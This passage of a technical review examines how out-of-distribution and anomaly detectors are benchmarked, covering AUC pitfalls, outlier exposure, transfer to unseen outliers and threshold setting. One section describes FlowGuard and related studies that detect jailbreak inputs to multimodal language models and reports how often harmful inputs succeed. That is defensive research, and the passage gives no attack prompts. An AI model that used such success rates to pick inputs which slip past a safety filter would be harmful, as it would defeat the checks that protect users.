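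Krumpl and colleagues tested neither one-class SVM nor Isolation Forest. A one-class SVM with a narrow kernel relies on distances to training points, as the nearest-neighbour score does, so it may be similarly stable. Isolation Forest works so differently that the study gives no indication of how it would perform.

### When the outliers look more normal than the data

Some of the AUCs reported above are under 0.5, and others are much lower. Hermary and colleagues also tested GPT4TS, which scores a window of readings by how badly it reconstructs them. Its AUC was 0.62 on the server data but 0.22 on the water-treatment data. Reversing the score would raise the water-treatment AUC to 0.78 but lower the server AUC to 0.38.

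In *Testing the Test* (2026), Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues studied this problem in a popular kind of benchmark. A researcher fits a detector to nine classes of a ten-class dataset, without using their labels, and treats the tenth class as outliers. Holding out each class in turn gives ten AUCs. The test seems realistic because the outliers come from the same source as the ID data, so the detector cannot identify them by differences in image quality.

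When one of ten classes is held out as OOD, outlier detection works only if that class lies outside the region that the other nine occupy. Those nine form a wide, varied mixture with many unusual images at its edges. If the held-out class falls near the middle, its images are close to many ID images and get low outlier scores, while the unusual ID images get high ones.

The result depends on which class is OOD. For example, suppose five classes have one feature, normally distributed within each class with standard deviation 1, and the class means are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The detector scores an input by its distance from the average of the four ID classes.

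| Mean of the held-out class | AUC |
|---|---|
| −2 or 2 | 0.83 |
| −1 or 1 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.25 |

Reversing the score would improve detection of the middle of the three classes but ruin it for the outer two. Density models had the same difficulty with images of house numbers and celebrities.

Ascárate and colleagues propose a measure called neighbourhood class leakage to predict when this will happen. For each image, they find its nearest neighbours in feature space and calculate the fraction that belong to a different class. If eight of a cat image's ten nearest neighbours are not cats, its leakage is 0.8. A dataset's leakage is the average over all its images. It is 0 if every image has neighbours only from its own class, and about 0.9 if ten equally common classes are mixed at random. Computing it requires no training but does require class labels, including those of the held-out class.

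They also measure direction instability, or how often the preferred direction changes. They compute the share of classes with an AUC above 0.55 and the share with an AUC below 0.45, then subtract the larger share from one. In the five-class example, two classes are above 0.55 and one is below 0.45, so the instability is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

Each result below is an average over three detectors: nearest neighbours, Isolation Forest and local outlier factor. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The autoencoder is a network trained to compress and rebuild the ID images.

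| Dataset | Features | Leakage | Share of AUCs below 0.5 | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Autoencoder | 0.23 | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder | 0.79 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | Autoencoder | 0.84 | 50% | 0.63 |

On both photographic datasets, close to half of the AUCs are below 0.5. Leakage clearly separates these datasets from the clothing pictures, but it is less informative within a dataset. The two Fashion-MNIST rows have almost the same leakage, yet one has about seven times as many AUCs below 0.5. The high instability on Imagenette also comes partly from AUCs close to 0.5, where the detector barely separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.

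Ascárate and colleagues argue that even if a stronger detector got the order right, a higher AUC on one labelled split would not give the score a consistent meaning for the next unknown class. That is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it applies to a given set of features, and pixels and autoencoder codes separate objects poorly. Features from a good classifier or contrastive network might have much lower leakage, but they tested neither.

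The problem can still occur with better features. Pasarkar and Dieng made artificial outliers by moving CIFAR-10 embeddings slightly in a random direction, away from the directions that separate the classes. On ResNet18 embeddings, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUC of 0.19 and the Mahalanobis score 0.56. The nearest-neighbour score probably did worse because each outlier stays very close to the embedding it came from, while the Mahalanobis score gives extra weight to directions in which ID embeddings vary little.

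The results also give reason not to compare AUCs from different benchmarks. The forest's AUC of 0.88 on CIFAR-10 with ViT embeddings comes from tasks with a single normal class, which occupies a much smaller region of feature space than nine or ten classes do. It therefore doesn't show how well a forest would detect inputs from an eleventh class given to a ten-class classifier. A developer with labelled ID classes could estimate this better by computing the leakage among them in the features the detector will use, then holding out each class in turn.

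### Settings chosen with labelled outliers

A detector fitted only to ID data can still benefit from labelled outliers if the developer uses them to choose its settings. Abdelzad and colleagues present their method as needing no OOD samples, and they fit the SVM without any. But they used the ID test images and TinyImageNet to choose the layer, then reported AUCs on both. They describe this openly and partly defend it by reporting that four different OOD datasets all led to the same layer for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. All four came from outside CIFAR-10, so the chosen layer may suit outliers with a different visual style but not new classes in the same style. They also chose the Gaussian kernel because it gave better results than linear or polynomial ones, which suggests that outliers guided this choice too.

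Krumpl and colleagues define their task as detection without OOD samples, even for calibration, but they chose the settings of adjustable detectors on a validation set that included outliers. They chose the number of neighbours for the nearest-neighbour detector this way, from five options between 50 and 1,000. The Mahalanobis detector had nothing to tune. Hermary and colleagues chose the window length with the best results, but they also report averages over all lengths. Choosing the length made little difference for Qwen2 on the server data, where the best length has an AUC of 0.68 and the average is 0.66.

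Pasarkar and Dieng measured the effect of such tuning most clearly. They used each detector's default settings for their main results, then repeated the benchmark with settings chosen using the labels. For the Isolation Forest, they tried 50 to 200 trees and 128 to 512 points per tree. Its AUC rose by at most 0.016 for any combination of dataset and network, so poor choices of these two settings do not explain why the forest trails the other detectors.

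Kernel methods can be far more sensitive to their settings. The benchmark included kernel principal component analysis, which also uses a Gaussian kernel. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 with ViT embeddings fell from 0.91 to 0.61 under the settings that worked best across the whole benchmark. A one-class SVM may be similarly sensitive to its kernel width, so trying several widths on the test outliers may give an AUC well above what a developer without outliers would get.

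## Tests on kinds of outlier the supervised detector never saw

A supervised detector learns from the outliers its developer has collected, but in use it will also receive other kinds. To measure how well it detects those, a researcher can train it on ID inputs and one kind of outlier, then test it on new ID inputs and a different kind of outlier. Diers and Pigorsch did this when they trained a classifier on food photographs and tested it on house numbers. The two kinds must not overlap, so *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, takes its training outliers only from datasets it does not use for testing.

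One hypothesis about the result is that outliers of all kinds resemble each other in feature space, so a detector trained to recognise food as an outlier will also recognise house numbers as outliers. The opposing hypothesis is that a supervised detector learns only the features that distinguish its own training outliers, and misses any outlier that lacks them.

Suppose, for example, that ID inputs have independent features, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The training outliers are the same except that feature 1 has a mean of 4. The best supervised score is then the value of feature 1. A simple one-class score is the distance from the centre of the ID data.

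| Score | AUC, feature 1 raised (training outliers) | AUC, feature 2 raised | AUC, feature 1 lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Distance, 2 features | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Distance, 2,048 features | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With two features, the one-class score is almost as good as the supervised detector on the training outliers and far better on the others. With 2,048 features, variation in the ordinary features overwhelms the signal in the one-class score. The supervised detector can ignore those features, given enough training data, so it would be the better choice if most future outliers also had a high value of feature 1.

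### Evidence that outliers have something in common

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced the fine-tuning method that Diers and Pigorsch later included in their comparison. Outlier Exposure adds a term to the usual training loss that penalizes confident outputs on auxiliary outliers, and it still bases the outlier score on the highest class probability.

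None of the test outliers came from the auxiliary datasets. These are some of the average AUCs:

| ID data | Auxiliary outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Web images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | Web images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia sentences | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 0.616 | 0.893 |

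On CIFAR-10, training with auxiliary outliers cut the false alarm rate from 35% to 9.5% when 5% of outliers were missed. Some of the test outliers looked nothing like the auxiliary ones. For example, a house-number classifier trained with web photographs as outliers got better at detecting emojis.

The method also helped density models. A PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10 usually rated house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUC of 0.158. Exposure to unrelated web photographs reversed this ranking and raised the AUC to 0.758.

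Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained an ordinary two-class network. In each test, one CIFAR-10 class was normal, random web images served as training outliers, and the other nine classes were the test outliers. The network's mean AUC was 0.961, compared with 0.901 for the best detector trained without outliers and 0.588 for the sphere version of the one-class SVM. Much of the gap between the network and the sphere detector is due to learned features, which the sphere detector lacked. On thirty ImageNet classes, the two-class network reached 0.977.

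They compared this network with a "hypersphere" version trained on the same images. An ordinary classifier divides its last feature space with a flat boundary, so the ID side is unbounded and can include outliers unlike anything in training. The hypersphere version gives an input a probability of exp(−‖z‖²) of being normal, where z is its feature vector, so the ID region is a ball. In practice, a slightly different distance worked best. On photographs the two did about equally well, with mean AUCs on CIFAR-10 of 0.961 for the ordinary classifier and 0.959 for the hypersphere version. On handwritten digits, with letters as training outliers, the hypersphere version did better.

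Ruff and colleagues suspected that photographs are informative outliers because each one contains patterns at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. To test this, they blurred the training outliers. Even slight blurring greatly lowered the AUC on ImageNet, and with enough blurring the ball did better than the flat boundary. The result fits their explanation, but blurring also makes it easy for the network to separate the training images by sharpness alone.

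The features of all these networks could change during training. A classifier fitted to the features of an unmodified network may transfer less well because those features stay fixed.

### A third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, tested a wide range of detectors on this problem. Their protocol, OD-test, uses three datasets at a time. They fitted each method to the ID dataset and used one outlier dataset to set its remaining parameters, which could be a single threshold or all the weights of a network. They then measured accuracy on equal numbers of ID inputs and inputs from a different outlier dataset, so guessing would score 50%.

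One study tested each method on 308 combinations of three datasets, and on 46 pairs in which the tuning and test outliers came from the same dataset. A two-class network trained directly on the images was almost perfect on the pairs, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the test outliers came from a third dataset.

Methods with more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers generally lost more accuracy on unseen kinds. ODIN, which has few settings to tune, did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%. A detector based on distances to the nearest training images matched or beat the others on images of 784 pixels but was close to guessing on larger ones.

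The 68% probably understates how well a detector trained on sensibly chosen outliers would transfer. Two of the outlier datasets were random noise, so in roughly a quarter of the combinations the network was trained to separate pictures from noise and then tested on separating pictures from other pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues found that noisy copies of ID images also make poor training outliers, because the network memorises the noise pattern.

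Shafaei and colleagues report no AUCs, so the fall in accuracy could come from a poor ranking or only from a threshold that suited the old outliers. They also did not test a detector that works without outliers, so their results show how far a supervised detector's accuracy can fall but not whether a one-class SVM or an Isolation Forest would have done better.

### Four numbers from a multimodal model

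Yeon and colleagues did compare the two approaches directly. Their detector, FlowGuard, is for language models that accept images, and the outliers are inputs that try to make such a model produce harmful content. FlowGuard runs the model three times and records its probabilities for the first token (roughly, the first word) of the reply. Call these distributions P_t for the text alone, P_v for the image with a neutral request to describe it, and P_m for the text and image together. The feature vector has four numbers:

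- U_v = KL(P_m ‖ P_t), which measures how far adding the image moves the prediction.
- U_t = KL(P_m ‖ P_v), which does the same for the text.
- R = 1 − JSD(P_t ‖ P_v), which measures how well the two separate predictions agree.
- S = [H(P_t) + H(P_v)]/2 − H(P_m), which measures how much combining the two reduces uncertainty.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts another. JSD is a symmetric version that lies between 0 and 1, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The idea is that text and image usually support each other in ordinary inputs, and harmful inputs disturb that support.

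They fitted an Isolation Forest to the vectors of 10,000 ordinary image-and-question pairs. For comparison, they trained supervised networks on one collection of harmful inputs, MM-SafetyBench, and tested every detector on that collection and two others. These are the AUCs:

| Detector | MM-SafetyBench | VLSafe | VLSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network, four numbers | 0.982 | 0.612 | 0.558 |
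| Supervised network, raw logits | 0.961 | 0.724 | 0.681 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.885 |
| Autoencoder | 0.785 | 0.634 | 0.605 |
| One-class SVM | 0.742 | 0.591 | 0.545 |

The supervised network is best on the collection it trained on but little better than chance on VLSU. The forest performs well on all three collections. The one-class SVM also trained without outliers, but it does slightly worse than the supervised network on both new collections, so training without labelled outliers cannot fully explain the forest's success.

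The four features suit the forest. A path of eight cuts tests each feature about twice on average, so the forest is unlikely to overlook an unusual value. Rescaling a feature does not affect the forest, but it changes the distances that a one-class SVM uses. R can vary by at most 1, while the two divergences have no upper limit, so without rescaling the divergences could dominate the distance. This or an unsuitable kernel width might explain the SVM's poor results.

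The feature S, used alone as a score, has an AUC above 0.88 on the harmful collections, about the same as the whole forest. The supervised network had S among its inputs and still did badly on VLSafe and VLSU, so it must have relied on some other pattern that held only in its training collection.

The forest's AUC is higher in another set of results in the same paper, which splits each collection by type of harmful input. Every AUC in that set is above 0.90. If both sets used the same ordinary inputs, the AUC for a whole collection would be a weighted average of the AUCs for its types. The lowest AUC for any type in VLSafe is 0.905, so the AUC for the whole collection could not be 0.878. The two sets must therefore use different inputs or procedures. The forest does much better than the supervised networks on the new collections in both sets, but its exact AUC is uncertain.

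### The claim about the "auto" threshold

Yeon and colleagues also compared scikit-learn's default threshold with fixed contamination values. They measured the share of harmless inputs flagged and the share of harmful inputs that succeeded. (Success is not quite the miss rate, because the model may refuse a harmful input that the detector let through.)

| Contamination | False alarm rate | Harmful inputs that succeeded |
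|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 11.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| 0.10 | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| "auto" | 2.4% | 8.2% |

They conclude that "auto" gives a better trade-off than any fixed value. This is impossible with a single fitted forest, because the setting moves only the threshold. The false alarm rate for "auto" lies between those of the 0.01 and 0.05 rows (1.3% and 5.2%), so its threshold must also lie between theirs. The share of harmful inputs that succeeded should then be between 9.5% and 11.4%, but the table has 8.2%.

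Interpolating between the fixed rows gives a false alarm rate of about 8.7% at a success rate of 8.2%. The 8.2% is unlikely to be a misprint, because the paper's main results average 8.4%. Perhaps the rows came from different forests or different test inputs. In any case, the table does not show that the default threshold has an advantage. The default threshold also has a low false alarm rate on these features, but it did not for every network that Diers and Pigorsch tested.

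### Hallucination detectors on new data

Supervised detectors on hidden-layer features can fail in the same way. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, studied detectors that read a language model's activations, the numbers in its hidden layers, to tell whether an answer contains unsupported claims. They trained detectors on the RAGTruth dataset and tested them on RAGTruth and on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. These are the AUCs for Llama 2 7B:

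| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest (supervised) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA, an earlier detector | 0.75 | 0.55 |

RAGTruth combines three tasks, which are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. For this model, 86% of the data-to-text answers contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the other answers. A rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination therefore has an AUC of 0.71. A classifier can identify the task perfectly from the activations, so it can score well on RAGTruth by recognising the task. Logistic regression had an AUC of only 0.64 to 0.69 within a single task, and 0.45 to 0.56 when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on one task and tested it on another.

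Testing on SQuAD is harsher than changing only the outliers, because it also changes the correct answers. The study included no detector fitted only to correct answers, so its results are evidence against these supervised detectors but not evidence that unsupervised ones would do better.

### When supervision transfers

The variety of the training outliers matters. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for how rare outliers are. The area was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with thirty and 85.3% with fifty. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to the ten CIFAR-10 classes hardly helped.

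Yet Ruff and colleagues got good results from a single outlier class. A network trained to separate cars from beavers detected other non-car images competitively, although the test contained no beavers. The ID data may explain the difference. Cars are a narrow class, so many of the differences between cars and beavers also separate cars from other objects. With a hundred ID classes, fewer of the differences from one outlier class would apply to other outliers. The first version of the OD-test study, *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* (2018), similarly reports that the number of ID classes affected accuracy more than the number of pixels did.

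Training on a large and varied outlier set doesn't guarantee good detection of new kinds of outlier either. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. Ordinary Outlier Exposure reached an AUC of 0.86, with a false positive rate of 69% at a 95% true positive rate.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) trained a detector on artificial outliers from 90 classes, 20 of which also occurred in the test images. Removing those 20 made detection worse. The paper attributes the loss to reduced variety, but it could also have occurred because the detector no longer trained on classes that appear in the test images. Removing 20 other classes instead would help distinguish the two explanations.

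A supervised detector's performance on unseen kinds of outlier also depends on how similar they are to the labelled ones. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained with and without one labelled class of outlier, at the same target false alarm rate. With tops as the normal clothing and shirts as the labelled outliers, the supervised version caught many more pullovers but did no better, and sometimes much worse, on items unlike shirts, such as boots. With sneakers as the labelled outliers, it caught at least 80% of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, while detection rates for the other items changed little.

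Ye and colleagues saw the most extreme effect in data on the misuse of mobile-phone frequencies. Training with labels for one kind of misuse raised the share detected from almost none to over 93% for that kind and a closely related one, but lowered it by over 50% for two other kinds. They suggest that outliers close to the normal data force large changes in the score, which make similar outliers easier to detect and the rest harder.

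Hendrycks and colleagues, however, found that bringing auxiliary text closer to the ID text improved detection, because it removed easy cues the network would otherwise learn. These findings are compatible if close outliers improve detection when they are varied enough to surround the ID data and worsen it when they all lie on one side of that data.

*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) describes a classifier whose only training outliers were blue. The normal images were red digits and the digit one in any colour. When the researchers altered outliers until the classifier labelled them normal, a blue zero came to look roughly normal, as it should. A cyan five and a yellow eight did not, which suggests that the classifier had not learned what makes a digit normal.

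Tests on language models follow the same pattern. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out one type of harmful prompt at a time. Detection was nearly perfect for three types with close relatives in the training data, and worse the more distinct a type was. In *BASIS* (2026), a classifier trained on any one of six related types of harmful input ranked the other five perfectly. *HACK* (2025) moved hallucination detectors between prompt settings on the same questions, and their performance changed by less than 5%.

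Distance does not fully explain the results, though. Web photographs helped a house-number classifier detect emojis, but Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure did not help a CIFAR-10 classifier detect handwritten digits, probably because the digits were so unlike the auxiliary photographs. They also found that exposure to outliers lowered the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on ID classes whose appearance had changed.

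Using more features can help a supervised detector and hurt an unsupervised one. In the FlowGuard results, the supervised network transferred better from the raw logits than from the four numbers, presumably because the logits contain useful information that the summary discards. When Yeon and colleagues applied the same unsupervised procedure to the model's final hidden layer, about 39% of harmful inputs succeeded on average, compared with 8% for the four numbers. A forest on thousands of features would probably have missed much of what S reveals. But the researchers chose the four numbers because they expected harmful inputs to disturb them, so the forest benefited from knowledge about outliers even though it never trained on one.

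## Studies of where the threshold is set

A detector needs a threshold to flag outliers, even if it ranks unfamiliar ones well. With a bad threshold, Diers and Pigorsch's forest had an error of 55% despite an AUC of 0.92. A developer without example outliers can set the threshold using the scores of ID inputs, a guess at how common outliers are, or inputs that the network gets wrong.

### A percentile of the ID scores

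The threshold is usually a percentile of the ID scores, either a plain one or the conformal version described earlier. The right percentile depends on how harmful false alarms are. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) filtered inputs to translation systems and chatbots with a threshold that lets at least 80% of ID inputs through, so up to one in five could be a false alarm. The threshold was set this way because even a well-prepared dataset may contain outliers.

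A small change in the threshold percentile can decide whether a detector catches a malicious program. In *Improving Router Security using BERT*, Carter, Mancoridis and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on a home router's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. They fitted an Isolation Forest to features of normal activity and tested it on malware. With contamination at 0.005, which puts the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the training scores, the forest missed every window of activity from a program that searches the file system, but it caught all of them with contamination at 0.015.

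So all of that program's windows must score between the 98.5th and 99.5th percentiles of normal activity. Measured against the training scores, the AUC is about 0.99 whichever threshold is used, but the miss rate is 100% with the threshold at the 99.5th percentile and zero at the 98.5th. In a live test that also smoothed the scores over time, target false alarm rates of 0.5% and 1.5% gave actual rates of 0.11% and 1.67%.

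The percentile rule fails when ID inputs change after calibration. Li, Sano and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Machine Anomaly Detection Leveraging Pretrained Time-series Model*, fitted detectors to normal records from two conveyor machines and tested them on a third, with 900 normal records and 100 faulty ones. They tried thresholds from the 90th to the 100th percentile of the training scores. On raw signals, every detector's F1 stayed near 0.18, which is what a detector gets by flagging all 1,000 records:

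F1 = 2 × 0.1 × 1/(0.1 + 1) = 0.18.

Even a threshold that no training record exceeded flagged nearly every normal record from the new machine. An Isolation Forest on 100 features from MOMENT, a pretrained time-series model, had an F1 score between 0.6 and 0.7 across the same range of thresholds. But choosing those 100 features required labelled faults from the first two machines.

*Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) reports that an Isolation Forest raised fewer false alarms than neural detectors when cloud-server data shifted, because its path lengths change little when all the data moves smoothly together. This is consistent with the way the forest scores points beyond the training range like points at the edge of that range. The same insensitivity can hide real outliers, and it did not always prevent false alarms in the conveyor results.

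### An audit of a 0.1% target

In *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, independent researcher Sánchez Andreu (2026) measured how far a percentile threshold can miss its target false-alarm rate. The data were vibration records from three runs of a test that wears out bearings. A network with fixed weights turned each short window of vibration into 1,280 features, and the outlier score was the Mahalanobis distance from 120 records taken early in the run. The threshold was the 99.9th percentile of those 120 records' scores, for a target of 0.1% false alarms. Sánchez Andreu then applied it to 250 other normal records from each run.

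| Run | Features | AUC | False alarm rate, target 0.1% | Faulty windows caught at a measured 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Untrained network | 0.70 | 16.58% | 10% |
| First | ImageNet network | 0.54 | 4.57% | 0.2% |
| Second | Untrained network | 1.00 | 0.50% | 77% |
| Second | ImageNet network | 0.997 | 2.05% | 7% |
| Fourth | Untrained network | 0.98 | 0.05% | 49% |
| Fourth | ImageNet network | 0.65 | 3.52% | 0.5% |

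An earlier version of the paper credited the "untrained" features to a network trained on signals from gravitational-wave detectors. Sánchez Andreu withdrew that claim after the audit found that a loading mistake had almost certainly left the network's weights random. The earlier version also said the two networks were compared at the same false alarm rate, but the fourth column shows that their rates differed.

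For the last column, Sánchez Andreu reset each threshold using the held-out normal records. In the second run, the ImageNet features have an AUC of 0.997 but catch only 7% of faulty windows at this strict setting. (The AUC compares whole records and the last column counts windows, so the two are not strictly comparable.)

One cause of the missed targets is that there were only 120 reference records. Each was cut into 31 overlapping windows, giving 3,720 in all, but windows from the same record resemble each other and carry much less information than 3,720 independent ones. Only four windows lie above the threshold, and all four could come from one odd record. A conformal threshold for a 0.1% target needs at least 999 independent calibration inputs. With 120 records, the lowest possible target is 1/121, or about 0.8%.

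Sánchez Andreu also used the same reference records to fit the detector and set its threshold. The estimated mean and covariance match the data used to fit them more closely than new data, so new normal windows tend to score higher than the fitted ones. With 3,720 independent Gaussian windows and a plain covariance estimate, the squared distance of a new window would average about 1.5 times that of a fitted one. Sánchez Andreu used a covariance estimate that reduces this overfitting but may not eliminate it.

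Overfitting should push every false alarm rate up, so it does not explain why the untrained features gave 0.05% in one run and 16.58% in another. Drift is another plausible cause, because the reference records come from early in a bearing's life and normal vibration may change as it wears. The audit does not isolate this effect, but in a second bearing dataset, reference data from outside the bearing's own series led to an average false alarm rate of 69% early in the test.

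Three runs scored by Mahalanobis distance can't be used to estimate the error for a one-class SVM or an Isolation Forest. But the SVM's ν and the Isolation Forest's contamination parameter also set the threshold from training scores, so a developer who relies on them to set the false alarm rate takes the same risk.

### A separate percentile for each class

A single percentile threshold can meet its target false alarm rate overall while the rate varies widely between classes. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) measured this variation in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* for several detectors, including a one-class SVM fitted to logits. With one threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, the SVM's rate on a CIFAR-10 network ranged from 2.2% to 9.4%, depending on the predicted class. On a network for 43 kinds of traffic sign, it ranged from zero to 99.2%, which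 means that for one kind of sign the SVM rejected almost every in-distribution image the network assigned to it.

Because the false alarm rate differs between classes, the overall rate also depends on the mix of classes. In the CIFAR-10 example, if inputs mostly came from the class with the highest rate, the overall rate would rise towards 9.4% even if the images in each class looked the same as before.

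Guarrera and colleagues' remedy is to group ID inputs by predicted class and take the 95th percentile within each group. A new input then faces the threshold of whichever class the network assigns to it. These are the SVM's average miss rates:

| Network | One threshold | One per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 37% | 41% |
| House numbers, WideResNet | 14% | 8% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 83% | 66% |
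| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 77% | 76% |

Separate thresholds worsen results by a few points on CIFAR-10 but help considerably where the single threshold gave the most uneven results. The miss rates are best-case figures because Guarrera and colleagues chose the SVM's settings using outliers from the test distribution.

The false alarm rates that Guarrera and colleagues report for separate thresholds also vary too little between classes. On CIFAR-10, every class had a rate between 5.0% and 5.1%, but with about a thousand calibration images and a thousand test images per class, chance alone would spread the rates by about one percentage point. They probably set the thresholds on the images they tested. A developer with fresh data would see more variation, especially with small classes. With 59 calibration inputs in a class, the realised rate has a standard deviation of 2.8 points around a 5%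 target, and with fewer than 19 the conformal rule cannot reach that target. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that classes with very few samples are a problem for their method.

### An assumed or estimated share of outliers

If the developer has a batch of unlabelled inputs that includes some outliers, they can instead set the threshold to flag a fixed share of the batch, called the contamination. This works perfectly if the detector ranks every outlier above every in-distribution input and the developer knows the true share of outliers. If 20 of 1,000 inputs are outliers and the ranking is perfect, a contamination of 0.1 flags 100 inputs, 80 of them false alarms. A contamination of 0.01 flags ten inputs and misses half the outliers.

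Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tried to estimate the share from the batch itself:

1. Ten detectors, among them an Isolation Forest and a one-class SVM, score every input, so each input becomes a list of ten scores.
2. A mixture model sorts these lists into clusters.
3. The method orders the clusters from most to least anomalous and estimates how likely it is that only the first one, the first two and so on contain outliers.
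4. It adds up the sizes of those clusters, weighted by these probabilities, to get a distribution for the share of outliers.

Step 3 also uses the developer's guesses of the chance that the batch has no outliers and the chance that more than 15% of it are outliers. Perini and colleagues set both to 1%, and changing them made little difference.

Any such estimate requires an assumption about the outliers, in this case that each cluster contains only normal inputs or only outliers. An OOD class whose scores overlap with those of ID inputs would violate this assumption.

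On 20 benchmark datasets and two sets of wind-turbine readings, the estimated share of outliers was off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 other rules. Using the estimate instead of the true share lowered F1 by about 12% on average. To isolate the effect of the threshold, Perini and colleagues measured this drop only for the detectors that did best on each dataset when given the true share. An error of 2.6 points is tolerable when 10% of inputs are outliers, but when only 1% are, an estimate of 3.6% would flag more than three times as many inputs as there are outliers.

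### The network's own mistakes

ID inputs that the network misclassifies are another substitute for outliers, and any developer with a labelled validation set already has some. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* proposed choosing the threshold that best separates correctly classified inputs from misclassified ones, then using it to detect OOD inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a collection of scenes and objects as outliers, the detection errors were as follows:

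| Network | Score | Threshold from real outliers | Threshold from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Maximum softmax | 11.6% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet | Learned confidence | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | Maximum softmax | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| WideResNet | Learned confidence | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | Maximum softmax | 11.7% | 12.3% |
| VGG13 | Learned confidence | 9.1% | 10.8% |

Setting the threshold without outliers lowered performance by at most 1.8 points. The resulting thresholds always gave more false alarms and fewer misses than the best threshold.

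Both scores measure the network's confidence, which tends to be low for both misclassified inputs and outliers. Distance-based detectors may score the two differently. In Krumpl and colleagues' study of 56 networks, replacing correctly classified ID inputs with misclassified ones lowered the AUC of maximum softmax much more than that of nearest neighbours. This suggests that nearest-neighbour detectors score misclassified inputs much like other ID inputs, so a threshold that rejected the misclassified inputs would also reject many correctly classified ones. A one-class SVM with a narrow kernel could have the same problem.

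### Error rates plotted against the threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a good detector should also tolerate a badly placed threshold. They plot the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold, for scores between 0 and 1. If both rates are close to zero over a wide middle range of thresholds, many thresholds would work. Their measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), is the mean of the areas under the two curves. It is 0 for a detector that gives every ID input 0 and every OOD input 1, about 0.5 for random scores, and 1 if the ID and OOD scores are swapped.

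To show what the AUC overlooks, they simulated the scores of nine detectors in three groups, with AUCs of 1.0, just over 0.95 and almost 0.85. One detector in the middle group had the worst AUTC of the nine. Its ID and OOD scores were so close together that a threshold set slightly too low would flag many ID inputs, and one set slightly too high would miss many outliers.

The AUTC has a simpler form that exposes a weakness. The area under the false alarm curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average OOD score, so

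AUTC = (1 + average ID score − average OOD score)/2.

AUTC depends only on the average ID score and the average OOD score, not on how much the two groups overlap. The detector in the opening example, with ID scores spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.40 and OOD scores from 0.42 to 0.48, has an AUC of 1.0 and an AUTC of 0.45. A second detector scores 70% of ID inputs 0 and the rest 1, and scores 70% of OOD inputs 1 and the rest 0. Its AUC is only 0.70, and it gets 30% of inputs wrong at any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, yet its AUTC is 0.30, which is much better because lower values are better.

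Rescaling the scores also changes the AUTC, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Stretching the narrow gap between 0.40 and 0.42 to fill most of the range would bring the first detector's AUTC close to 0 without changing its ranking of the inputs. A one-class SVM's scores have no natural range from 0 to 1, so its AUTC depends on how the researcher rescales them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that the measure gives false alarms and misses equal weight and penalizes scores that correctly express uncertainty as a probability between 0 and 1.

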